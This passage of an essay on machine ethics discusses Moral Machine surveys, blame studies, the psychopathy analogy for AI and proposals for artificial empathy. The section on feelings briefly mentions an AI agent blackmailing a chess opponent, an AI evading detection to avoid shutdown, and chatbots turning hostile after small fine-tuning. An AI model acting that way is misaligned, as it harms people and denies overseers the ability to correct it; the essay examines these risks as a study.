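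The visitors chose to take part, and nobody made sure they resembled their country's population. Awad and colleagues checked the results by reweighting the sample and pointed out that the clusters fit known cultural groupings. That is some evidence that the answers weren't random noise, but it can't show that they match what a representative sample would have said. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". Like other trolley cases, the website's dilemmas also left out uncertainty.

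### An answer the website did not offer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the website had produced preferences for inequality by leaving out this option. In their main study, they asked 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain eight general questions. A random half had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also say that cars should treat both groups equally.

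Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the wording had made equality too attractive. The first two options described killing one group to save another, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The team pointed out that one could describe the same policy as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering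 personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But the new wording lowered support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

The team also had unpublished data from its own website. After finishing the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine features to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preference for the young remained strong, but the preference for people of high status disappeared, even though these visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas.

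The table compares the methods on five features.

| Feature | Choices in the dilemmas | Sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more people | Save more people | Save more people |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Treat equally |
| Obeying the law | Save the lawful | Save the lawful | Treat equally in the first study, narrowly save the lawful in the second |
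| Social status | Save those of high status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Save women, weakly | Treat equally | Treat equally |

The sliders are not a neutral test of age, because they started at positions that reflected each visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had spared children found the slider already set towards the young and had to move it to ask for equal treatment. To allow for this, the team also looked only at people who had moved the slider, and still found a preference for the young. But those people had seen the starting position too, and they had just made 13 choices that often set young against old. So it remains unclear whether most people want a car to favour children.

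The results for gender and status are clearer, and they show that a machine that copies people's verdicts on individual cases can violate the rules people want it to follow. A machine trained on forced choices between men and women would learn to save women, although nearly everyone who had the option wanted cars to ignore sex.

### One standard for drivers, another for cars

In several experiments, people wanted different things from a driverless car than from a human driver, so a car that acted like a good human driver would not have satisfied them.

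Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, asked 316 people in two online experiments to judge either a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person for the good of many. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the human for failing to act. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, yet they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found evidence of this asymmetry in three more studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States placed more blame on robots that failed to intervene. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites over 80 experiments whose authors concluded that people judge machines mainly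 by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

According to these results, a car that imitated the least blameworthy human would stay on course, and people would blame it for that. The experiments don't rule out that people hold the human and the robot to the same standard of right action. They may think both should save the larger group, but excuse the human because he might have panicked or been unable to bring himself to kill. Even then, they would be treating the driver's inaction as something a car should not copy.

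The experiments in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) come closer to the case at the bend. In the first, 254 people in China read about a car that another vehicle had hit from behind. The car would kill two pedestrians if it stayed in its lane or one if it turned sharply. The driver was either an experienced man, "Mr. Y", or an AI system of equal skill. Participants rated how permissible they found the decision-maker on a five-point scale, both before and after learning the decision.

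Averaged over both ratings, the man scored 4.02 if he swerved and 3.03 if he didn't, while the AI scored 2.94 and 2.43. People preferred the harm-minimising choice, swerving, from both, but they rated the AI that swerved below the man who didn't. Half of each average comes from a rating given before the participants knew what the car would do, so the AI's scores partly reflect how they felt about an AI making such a decision at all, as well as what they thought of its choice.

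The second experiment, with 269 people, replaced the single pedestrian with a cliff, so the car's driver would die if it swerved. Before participants knew the outcome, the man's average score was 4.00 and the AI's was 2.27. When the man stayed in his lane and killed two pedestrians, his average fell from 4.03 to 2.92, although the paper's text describes this change as an improvement. When the AI did the same, its average rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Participants also felt more contempt, anger and disgust towards an AI that drove off the cliff than towards a man who did.

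These reactions make sense given whose life is at stake. A man who drives off a cliff to spare two strangers sacrifices his own life, but an AI that makes the same turn kills its passenger, who may not have agreed to it. Someone could therefore admire the man and still not want a car that imitates him.

The experiments don't agree on how people's standards for humans and machines differ. Malle's participants wanted a robot to minimise harm more than they wanted a human to. In Dong's pedestrian case, swerving improved the man's score more than the AI's, though that difference could be due to chance. In Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey, people rated a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, but were more willing to have the law enforce it on the algorithm. Some of these disagreements may arise because the experiments asked different questions, about blame,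 permissibility and legal enforcement. An engineer can conclude that people's verdicts on a driver are an unreliable guide to their verdicts on a car, but not that cars should always save more lives than drivers would.

The experts interviewed in *‘That’s just weird’* disagreed too. Some thought a driverless car merely carries out its programmers' instructions, while others took seriously the idea that it makes a life-or-death choice. One wanted to hold cars to a higher standard than human drivers because cars can use more information in less time. Another thought that a response fixed in advance by training involves an intent to kill, unlike a driver's reflex.

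This affects which data engineers should collect. Pucci and Gagliardi quote a proposal that ethical systems "should be based on human decisions made in the same context", a view that Sütfeld's group drew from its driving simulations. Awad and colleagues think that what drivers do is irrelevant. A car doesn't have to imitate a frightened driver's reflexes, because engineers can program it to do what people think best when they consider the question calmly. Those considered judgments seem a better target, given how many people in Samuel's simulator hit five pedestrians when the next lane was empty. Using them also means that the *same verdicts* have to be verdicts about cars, and the Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", was at least about cars.

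### From "people prefer" to "the car ought"

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people want. The philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine on this ground in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He thinks the argument behind the project fails at every step. As he reconstructs it, researchers find out what the public prefers and use that finding to persuade manufacturers and buyers that cars have the best available solutions. They then treat public agreement as moral permission for a manufacturer to program its cars to spare some people and condemn others.

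In 2018, Awad and colleagues on the Moral Machine team hoped to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", and Harris's objection applies to that hope. But they also wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on sparing children, and that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. The objection mostly does not apply to these claims.

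Bigman and Gray give an example of why people's preferences aren't enough to decide what a car should do. If the Moral Machine website had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the answers might have revealed a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should act on it. The Moral Machine team would reject that conclusion too. But anyone who rejects it is using a moral standard that didn't come from the survey, and the same standard could apply to the website's other findings.

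*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes this selection without announcing it. It proposes moral principles for testing driving software and draws on the Moral Machine for support. It cites the nearly universal preference for humans over pets, and it argues that cars should take account of whether people obey traffic rules. Yet its first principle is that cars should treat different individuals equitably, which is hard to reconcile with the preferences of the website's respondents for women and for people of high status. The survey results alone can't explain why some findings became principles and others did not.

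In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) has a different objection, to using dilemmas to measure how ethical a machine is. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a way of scoring a system on it. To benchmark a program that recognises pictures, researchers compare its labels with the correct ones. If they benchmark a driverless car on the Moral Machine, they compare its choices with those of the average visitor. The score measures agreement with the visitors, but LaCroix objects that researchers often present it as a measure of morality. A company could advertise a car as ethical because it did well on such a test.

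LaCroix thinks this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Like Keeling, he values them for showing which details change people's intuitions. Any conclusion takes the form "if you have these intuitions, this is what accounts for them." Foot used the tram case this way to think about abortion. LaCroix thinks a moral dilemma has no right answer by design, so using one to mark a machine right or wrong is a category mistake.

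LaCroix considers an objection from moral anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts. If they are right, public opinion may be the closest thing to a standard anyone can have. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because researchers who measure opinion should still say that they are measuring opinion. That demand is sensible, but it weakens his case against the practice, because a company that openly advertised a car as matching public opinion would not be making a category mistake.

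His claim that dilemmas have no right answers also goes too far. Foot thought it obvious that her tram driver should steer towards one man rather than five. A car that killed a child to save a cat would fail a moral test, even though philosophers still disagree about the footbridge case. Engineers can reasonably use clear cases to catch bad software, as long as they don't treat a pass as proof that the car is morally dependable. A score for agreeing with the majority means much less when people are divided.

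### What surveys can legitimately do

Defenders of surveys can appeal to legitimacy. Driverless cars distribute risk among people who never chose to have them on the road, and those people have a claim to some say in how that risk is distributed. Awad and colleagues argued that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the matter alone. They also raised the more practical concern that people may refuse to use the cars if the public rejects the experts' solution.

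Practical acceptance matters less than legitimacy. A company could win acceptance by protecting its customers at the expense of pedestrians, as long as few people noticed. LaCroix cites a similar worry from Hubert Etienne, who thinks the project relies on what is socially acceptable rather than on what is fair or right. A legitimate decision would need to give those who bear the risk a proper say, and the Moral Machine isn't well suited to that. Its team suggested that its visitors were probably similar to the technically minded people who would use driverless cars first. That is helpful to a company studying its market, but a public decision also has to represent people who will only ever meet these cars on foot. Even a representative majority would not be entitled to choose whatever it liked. German law forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics, and such a rule exists partly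 to protect people from being outvoted.

In 2020, Awad and colleagues defended a more modest use of the results. They agreed that policy experts should make the rules, rather than voters in a referendum, but said that experts could use public preferences to break a tie when they disagree. Experts also need to know when they are rejecting a popular preference, such as the one for saving children, so that they can explain their decision. The team said the website's data were not enough to program a car. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a related "hybrid" method, in which some researchers combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

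This approach treats survey answers as evidence, which can be good or bad. The preference for saving more people appears under all three methods in the table, so a car that ignored how many people it could save would need a strong justification. The preference for high status disappears when people can state their view directly, which suggests a bias they would rather not have. A car that ignores status departs from the verdicts people gave in the dilemmas and is better for it. Matching every human verdict is therefore unnecessary for moral dependability and could make a car worse. But if a verdict survives different questions and further thought, engineers whose car departs from it should suspect that they have missed something.

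Evidence from swerve dilemmas also has to apply to the choices that cars really make. Awad and colleagues give an example of the statistical trolley problem. Suppose that ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce this to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and Program B to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Twenty people would die under either program, so counting deaths can't decide between them. Program B would give almost all of the benefit to passengers and leave cyclists barely safer than before. The Moral Machine's visitors had only a weak preference between pedestrians and passengers, and they were choosing between small groups who faced certain death. A government could ask people about Programs A and B directly, but even if most voters travelled by car, it would also have to decide whether the 19 cyclists' families had a fair complaint.

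## Does a dependable moral machine need feelings?

A driverless car could follow every rule the public wanted and still not care whether it hit anyone. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a group of researchers at the University of Southern California, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who think this alone makes a machine untrustworthy. They compare AI to sociopaths, who feel little or no concern for other people's pain. AI feels nothing at all, so it also lacks the fear of punishment that restrains some sociopaths. Developers often train chatbots to give sympathetic answers, but sociopaths also learn to do this and still hurt people.

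The argument has three premises:

1. Human moral restraint depends on emotion, and especially on empathy.
2. People who lack these emotions, such as psychopaths, do wrong even though they know the rules.
3. A machine without feelings resembles those people in the way that matters.

Anyone who accepts all three should expect an unfeeling machine to be undependable, however well it knows the rules.

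### What psychopaths know and do

Psychologists usually assess psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, on which an assessor scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2. Some traits concern coldness, such as a lack of empathy or remorse, while others concern manipulation, impulsiveness and a criminal record. Psychopaths therefore do wrong partly by definition, because someone who had always behaved well could hardly get a high score.

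It is less clear how well psychopaths understand right and wrong. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, describes studies from the 1990s by the psychologist James Blair and colleagues. Most people think that moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, differ in kind from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopaths in these studies didn't make the distinction. Some knew the rule against hitting but apparently thought of it as etiquette. When the researchers asked why it was wrong to hit a child to make her cry, they replied, "It's not socially acceptable".

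Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 88 male prisoners while they watched short scenes of one person harming or helping another. In half the runs the prisoners judged whether a scene took place indoors, and in the other half whether the action was wrong. When they judged right and wrong, the amygdala responded less to harm in those with higher psychopathy scores, but they answered just as accurately. The scenes were easy to judge, so psychopaths might not do as well in hard cases. Still, it seems two people can reach the same verdict with different emotional responses.

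Dual-process theory predicts that people with little aversion to harming others will make more harm-minimising choices, as patients with prefrontal damage did. Some studies have found this in psychopaths and others haven't. According to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), psychopathic traits affect what people say they would do in a dilemma but not what they think is acceptable.

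In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) gave dilemmas like the footbridge case to 60 male offenders in German prisons and psychiatric institutions. The offenders rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person for many, and how likely they would be to do it. In the first set of dilemmas, they did little more than give these ratings. In the second, they then saw two faces showing an emotion and guessed whether the victim in the dilemma was a man or a woman. In the third, they had to say which emotion they had probably caused in the victim.

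The total psychopathy score did not predict the offenders' answers. Coldness didn't predict their answers to the first set either, but in the other two sets the colder offenders approved less of the sacrifice and were less willing to make it. Dual-process theory suggests the opposite. Hauser and colleagues think a cold person may refuse to sacrifice anyone because he doesn't want to get involved, not because he respects the victim's rights.

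The faces may not have caused this result. The three sets used different dilemmas, which the researchers had not assigned at random. Each face also appeared only after an offender had answered, so it could influence only his later answers. Before the researchers adjusted for other traits, the correlation between coldness and approval of the sacrifice was −0.20 in the first set, −0.28 in the second and −0.20 in the third. Only the second was statistically significant, but the three are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment gives little reason to think that emotional faces change what cold people choose, but it is evidence against the simple idea that coldness makes people minimise harm.

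*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, helps explain why the results conflict. In a standard dilemma, someone might approve of a sacrifice because he cares about the five lives or because he doesn't mind breaking the rule against killing. A newer method separates these motives by varying the consequences and the rules independently. People with strong psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to moral rules, and in some studies to consequences as well. So someone with these traits who would push the man off the footbridge may not be trying to save the other five.

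Empathy is also probably not what keeps most people from harming others. Hauser and colleagues cite research in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that psychopaths also have trouble governing themselves rationally, which might explain much of their behaviour. Nerantzi describes "subclinical" psychopaths, who are cold and manipulative but not especially impulsive, and who often do well in white-collar jobs. They can harm people, but they don't lead the chaotic and violent lives that make psychopathy seem to show what happens without empathy.

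Semler recounts Jeanette Kennett's argument that autistic people lack empathy but still reason morally, so empathy can't be necessary for moral reasoning. Elisa Aaltola replies that working out what others feel and sharing their feelings are different kinds of empathy. Autistic people may find the first hard but do have the second, she argues, whereas psychopaths are good at the first and bad at the second. If Aaltola is right, autistic people are not an example of morality without shared feeling.

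### Coldness without human motives

Even if coldness does make people dangerous, the danger also depends on their human motives. Hare's checklist for psychopathy includes a craving for stimulation and an inflated sense of self-worth, and someone with those motives is dangerous without remorse to restrain them. A motion planner has no such motives. Nerantzi takes the comparison with psychopaths seriously but agrees that it isn't literal. Psychopaths have impaired moral emotions, while AI has none because, as far as anyone can tell, it isn't sentient, meaning that it can't feel pleasure or pain.

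But a machine can do harm without vices. Nerantzi compares subclinical psychopaths with AI agents that choose whatever action best achieves their goal. If such an agent's only goal is to win at chess, it has no reason not to blackmail its opponent. Crable imagines a program that schedules operations and starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more. In both examples, the danger comes from what the goal leaves out. A driverless car that counted only its passenger's risk would endanger cyclists without any malice. Its engineers could correct this without making the car feel pity, by giving the cyclists' risk a weight, as Geisslinger's team did.

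Nerantzi also describes Elliot, a patient of Damasio's who became emotionally flat after damage to his frontal lobes and struggled even to choose a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought that Elliot could no longer give his options different values. People may well need emotion to do this, but a motion planner doesn't, because its cost function gives every path a number.

Language models are a harder case because they learn from human writing and may pick up human vices from it. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher in the California group, told Crable that a few wrong answers to trivia questions could lead a chatbot to make racist remarks and talk about killing humans. Lulla has also found it easy to get chatbots to act out psychopathic personalities, but when she prompts them to be unusually kind, they become only neutral. Nobody can assume that these systems lack the motives a psychopath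 fails to restrain.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Several researchers want to build the missing emotions into machines. The Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada starts with pain. His design, as Chella (2023) explains in *Artificial consciousness*, gives a robot a model of the nervous system's response to pain and a simulated mirror neuron system. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Seeing someone in pain would activate the robot's own pain system, and this would be the beginning of empathy. The plan describes how empathy might arise, but not whether an empathic robot would treat people well.

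In 2019 Damasio and his former student Kingson Man proposed robots that have to look after their own bodies. Living things keep their temperature, energy and other internal conditions within the range they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. If a robot did the same, moving away from its stable state would work like a bad feeling, and moving back towards it like a good one. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* covered the idea but noted that real robots have no feelings.

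Damasio recently received a US patent for this approach. As Crable describes it, engineers would give an AI internal variables that represent its "health". Bad actions would upset these variables and good ones would stabilise them. Someone would have to decide in advance which actions were bad, so the machine's feelings would depend on its programmers' moral judgement.

Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and colleagues argued for artificial empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They too objected to machines that only imitate sympathy, and thought a machine had to be vulnerable itself before it could share anyone's distress. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act as if "harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

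Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version in simulation. Two agents each have either high or low energy. One, the possessor, controls the food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it gets food, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward is any fall in its drive, a number that is high when its energy is low.

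When the drive depended only on the possessor's own energy, it rarely shared. Letting it observe the partner's energy made almost no difference. It learned to keep both agents fed only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + (0.5 × partner's drive)

Some possessors had this coupling and could also observe the partner's energy, and they learned to pass food when the partner most needed it.

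The extra term can make sharing worthwhile for the possessor. An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of its own drive rising by about 2.94, which is an expected rise of 0.29. The partner's drive falls by 2.94, which counts as a benefit of 1.47 to a possessor with the coupling and nothing to one without it. A possessor that looks only one step ahead should share whenever the weight on the partner's drive is above 0.1.

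In a later experiment, the possessor had to carry food along a track and work out its partner's energy from an outward expression. It did this by learning how its own expressions matched its own energy. Runs lasted about 350 steps when the possessor only observed its partner, and between about 2,100 and 2,800 when it had the coupling. The method depends on both agents expressing their energy in the same way, which Yoshida and Man built in. A car has no face or nervous system, so it couldn't learn to recognise a cyclist's pain by studying itself.

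These results support part of the psychopathy argument, because knowing about the partner's distress was useless without a motive to relieve it. But the motive came from a term in a formula. Yoshida and Man call it "affective empathy", though the results don't require the agents to have felt anything. The possessor didn't need to be vulnerable either. On the same calculation, a possessor with no needs of its own would have even more reason to share, since it would lose nothing by sharing.

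Giving a machine needs of its own could make it less safe. A car that valued its own bodywork might endanger a pedestrian to protect it. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only encourage it to evade detection, and an AI that wanted to survive would presumably have more reason to do so.

Jonas Kaplan, another member of the California group, gives a better reason for wanting something like empathy. If a system is flexible enough to do things its makers didn't anticipate, some of those things may be bad. Engineers can't write a rule for every case, so they want the machine to have a general concern for others that carries over to new cases. That seems right, but concern for others doesn't have to grow out of concern for oneself, even if it does in mammals.

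Researchers have treated guilt in the same functional way. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* reports on simulated populations of very simple software agents, in which "guilt" benefited the agents and increased cooperation. The agents changed their behavior, and the result doesn't depend on whether they felt bad.

### Can something that feels nothing be a moral agent?

So far, "feeling" has meant anything that functions like an emotion. Many people who say that a moral machine needs feelings mean conscious ones, such as pain that the machine actually experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that nothing can be a moral agent without conscious feelings. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without ever feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz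 thinks algorithms are a limited kind of zombie, because they do some of the things that people do but feel nothing.

Véliz holds that moral agents are answerable for their actions, so they must be able to act for moral reasons. To treat someone's pain as a reason, an agent needs to know from experience what pain is like. A robot that carries a stranger's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It doesn't know how aching arms feel and has no desire to relieve them. An unfeeling machine could have a list of "values", each weighted by importance, but Véliz argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

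Semler disagrees, and examines four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. None of them seems to require consciousness. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is wrong. People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though they can't imagine what an octopus's suffering is like. Semler also imagines a zombie that injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. It isn't obvious that the zombie would escape responsibility just because it had never been hurt itself.

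Véliz can answer the octopus example because she thinks people need only some experience of pleasure and pain, not the same experience as the victim, and everyone who worries about octopuses has felt both. Semler replies that defenders of this view still have to explain why a little experience of pain makes such a difference to understanding morality in general. But Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative.

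This dispute is about blame, not dependability. Chella describes a simulation in which Paul Bello and Will Bridewell had a program drive a car that hit a pedestrian. In one version, the program's attention was on the middle of the road when the pedestrian walked into the car's path. In the other, its attention was on the pedestrian and it steered to hit him. Bello and Bridewell hold the program responsible only in the second version. But a car that kept making the first mistake would be unfit for the road, even though it would not be to blame.

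Véliz is mainly concerned with accountability too. She fears that if people blame algorithms, the companies behind them will escape blame and become reckless. That is a good reason to keep holding people responsible, even if the machine were very reliable.

One of her arguments does concern dependability. Programmers might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would eventually meet a case they hadn't thought of. This is a fair warning about any system that relies on a few simple rules, but feelings can be poor proxies too. A parent who hates to hear her son cry has to overrule that feeling to hold him still for the needle. She can do it because she knows what the vaccine is for, and a machine would need that knowledge whether or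 not it had feelings.

### The case against a feeling machine

Some writers think feelings often make moral decisions worse. Hauser and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, among others, for the view that empathy is too biased to be a fair guide. On the road, empathy would probably favour whoever the driver can see. In the invented case with two pedestrians in the lane and perhaps a bystander out of sight, a driver would feel for the pedestrians much more readily, though the bystander could die just as easily.

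Fear and anger cause other problems. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggested that robotic weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not impair their decisions. A frightened driver may likewise freeze or oversteer. Fear can help by focusing attention on a threat, as when Nerantzi's hiker meets a bear and stops noticing the beautiful trees. But a planner can give priority to the nearest hazard without fear, and it can keep track of the cars behind at the same time.

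According to Chella, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. The scale of the suffering could be enormous, since a company can copy the same software into every car it makes. Chella also describes a more hopeful idea, discussed by Metzinger and by Agarwal and Edelman, that engineers could limit a conscious machine's suffering by giving it experiences like those of Buddhist meditation. This doesn't fit well with Damasio's proposal, which relies on the machine finding some states bad, because a car that stayed serene whatever happened to it would have no distress of its own to extend to other people.

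Anyone who wants to make machines safe by giving them feelings faces a difficult choice. A machine whose distress is only a number that guides its behaviour can be safe without feeling anything. But if the distress hurts, its makers have created a being that can be wronged, and its suffering would have to count in the swerve dilemma alongside everyone else's.

### What a feeling would add at the bend

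Suppose the car at the bend dreads both hitting the three people and turning towards the man on the pavement. It would do whichever it dreaded less. Engineers would have to set the strength of each dread, directly or through training, so they would face the same choice of weights as the engineers of an unfeeling car, and the car's feelings wouldn't help them work out which weights were right.

Feelings probably do more good before and after an emergency than during it. Dread may make a driver slow down outside a school, though a car can do the same using its map or its predictions. A driver who has hit a child may be more careful for years. But after a driverless car's collision, engineers can find the fault and correct it in the whole fleet, which no driver's remorse could do. They will do this only if someone at the company cares enough to look for the fault, or a regulator makes them.

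## Does it need brain-like judgement, or would rules and calculation do?

Engineers can program an unfeeling car to give a cyclist's risk any weight they like, but only because they have thought of cyclists. Eventually the car will meet something nobody thought of. People usually cope with such surprises without looking up a rule, so some philosophers conclude that a machine would need similar judgement before anyone could depend on it. This is a version of the demand for the *same process*.

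### Rules that nobody can finish writing

Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, makes a careful version of this argument. He asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, leaving aside whether it can deserve blame. He thinks this takes "moral sensitivity", the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. He draws on philosophers inspired by Aristotle, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who compares the skill to playing jazz. It also resembles perception, because a good person often sees that somebody needs help without having to work it out.

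These philosophers also think that moral sensitivity is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules can capture it. However subtle the rules, cases will turn up where it would be wrong to apply them mechanically. Graff imagines a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. Its programmers might write a rule that the robot should tell his family if he refuses and his refusal puts his life at risk. But whether that is right depends on how clearly he is thinking and how his family treats him. The programmers could add that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but they would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

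The robot could learn from examples instead. A neural network finds relevant features for itself, so nobody has to list them. Graff worries that it may find the wrong ones, because any finite set of examples fits many different patterns. Suppose the man can't eat gluten but sometimes forgets, and the robot learns to stop him from buying bread. When gluten-free bread comes onto the market, the robot might stop him from buying that too, because it has learned what bread looks like but not why he should avoid it. Graff thinks people tend to get the point of such examples because they share a biology and an upbringing. If someone misses it, others can explain it and judge from the reply whether the person has understood. Engineers can only give a neural network more examples and train it again.

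Graff accepts that a learned system might do as well as a good person, or better, but objects that nobody could know this in advance. Engineers can, however, make some checks that parents and teachers can't, such as running the corrected robot through thousands of simulated shopping trips, with bread of many shapes, before they let it near a patient. Graff could reply that they will only simulate what they think of, which was the original problem. That is true, but people's explanations are also imperfect evidence of what they will do later. A learner driver can explain perfectly why one should slow down near a school and still forget to do it.

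It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to cars. Graff traces uncodifiability largely to human relationships, each of which has its own history. The driver at the bend has no history with the people in the lane, and German law forbids a car to weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Graff thinks moral machines may work in some limited areas, especially where people act for the public and should not use personal discretion. His example is disaster triage, in which medical staff divide scarce resources among casualties, and for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees. But he also warns of the Dutch tax office, which falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of considering each case.

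Graff mentions driverless cars only briefly. He says we might agree that traffic calls for personal discretion and still allow the cars, because they could save many lives even if they sometimes made the wrong moral decision. So he doesn't make human-like judgement a condition for allowing a car on the road. However, a car that was merely better than the average driver might not be morally dependable.

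An article in The Conversation, written in response to the Moral Machine results, makes the stronger claim that a car would need general AI to make a moral decision. It describes general AI as the ability to converse, enjoy music, find things funny and make moral judgements, and predicts that this probably won't exist in our lifetime. The prediction already looks too pessimistic, since language models now converse fluently and can explain why a joke is funny. The article also treats these abilities as if they had to come together, but a car doesn't need to enjoy music to know a great deal about how people behave in streets, which it does need to know.

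### Three designs at the bend

Suppose the three people in the lane are removal men carrying a large mattress on its edge, so that only their feet are visible. As before, the car can't stop in time, and there is a man on the pavement. A car could handle this using written principles, a calculation of expected harm, or a mixture of rules and learning.

A simple written rule might be that the car must never steer towards a person to avoid an object. If three men are in the car's path but the software recognises only a mattress, the car will stay on course and hit them. The rule could still be defensible, even though the car applied it to the wrong situation.

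Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, describes a more sophisticated program. It uses the philosopher Immanuel Kant's test that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Singh represents each principle, or maxim, by three parts:

maxim = (circumstances, act, goal)

The program prohibits a maxim that would defeat its own goal if everyone followed it. For example, someone might adopt the maxim "when I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". If everyone did this, lenders would stop lending and false promises would no longer get anyone money. Singh wrote the test in a formal logic of obligation and added it to Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs.

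The program can distinguish lies from jokes. A lie works only if someone believes it, while a joke can succeed even if nobody does. Singh also assumes that people would stop believing a statement if everyone lied about it. From these assumptions, the program proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. It can also list the facts behind each proof, so a person who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute.

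Singh mentions a swerve dilemma as a reason to build such systems, but demonstrates the program on lies and jokes. At the bend, the test might start with the maxim "when braking won't stop me hitting three people, I will steer towards one person, to save the three". If every car followed it, the three would still be saved, so the maxim passes. The maxim "when braking won't stop me hitting three people, I will stay on course, to avoid endangering someone on the pavement" seems to pass too. The test would therefore permit either action, which may be the right moral answer, but the engineers would need something else to decide which one the car takes.

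The verdict also depends on how somebody words the maxim. Singh gives the example "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because so few people could act on it. To rule it out, the program would need the information that a person's name is morally irrelevant. Singh says translating real situations into maxims is still an open problem. In the mattress case, the car would have to recognise that there were men in the lane, which Graff thinks is the hardest part, before it could form a suitable maxim and begin the proof.

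A car that calculates expected harm has the same difficulty in numerical form. Suppose that each removal man, if he is there, has a 0.3 chance of dying when the car stays on course, and that the man on the pavement has a 0.5 chance of dying when it swerves. If the software thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone is behind the mattress, the sums are:

- Staying on course: 0.05 × (3 × 0.3) = 0.045 expected deaths
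- Swerving: 0.5 expected deaths

The car stays on course. But mattresses don't cross roads by themselves. If the software accounts for this and puts the chance at 99%, staying on course has an expected toll of 0.891 and the car swerves. The switch happens at a chance of about 56%. The moral weights are the same throughout, so a car with excellent values could still do the wrong thing because its software lacked information about how mattresses move.

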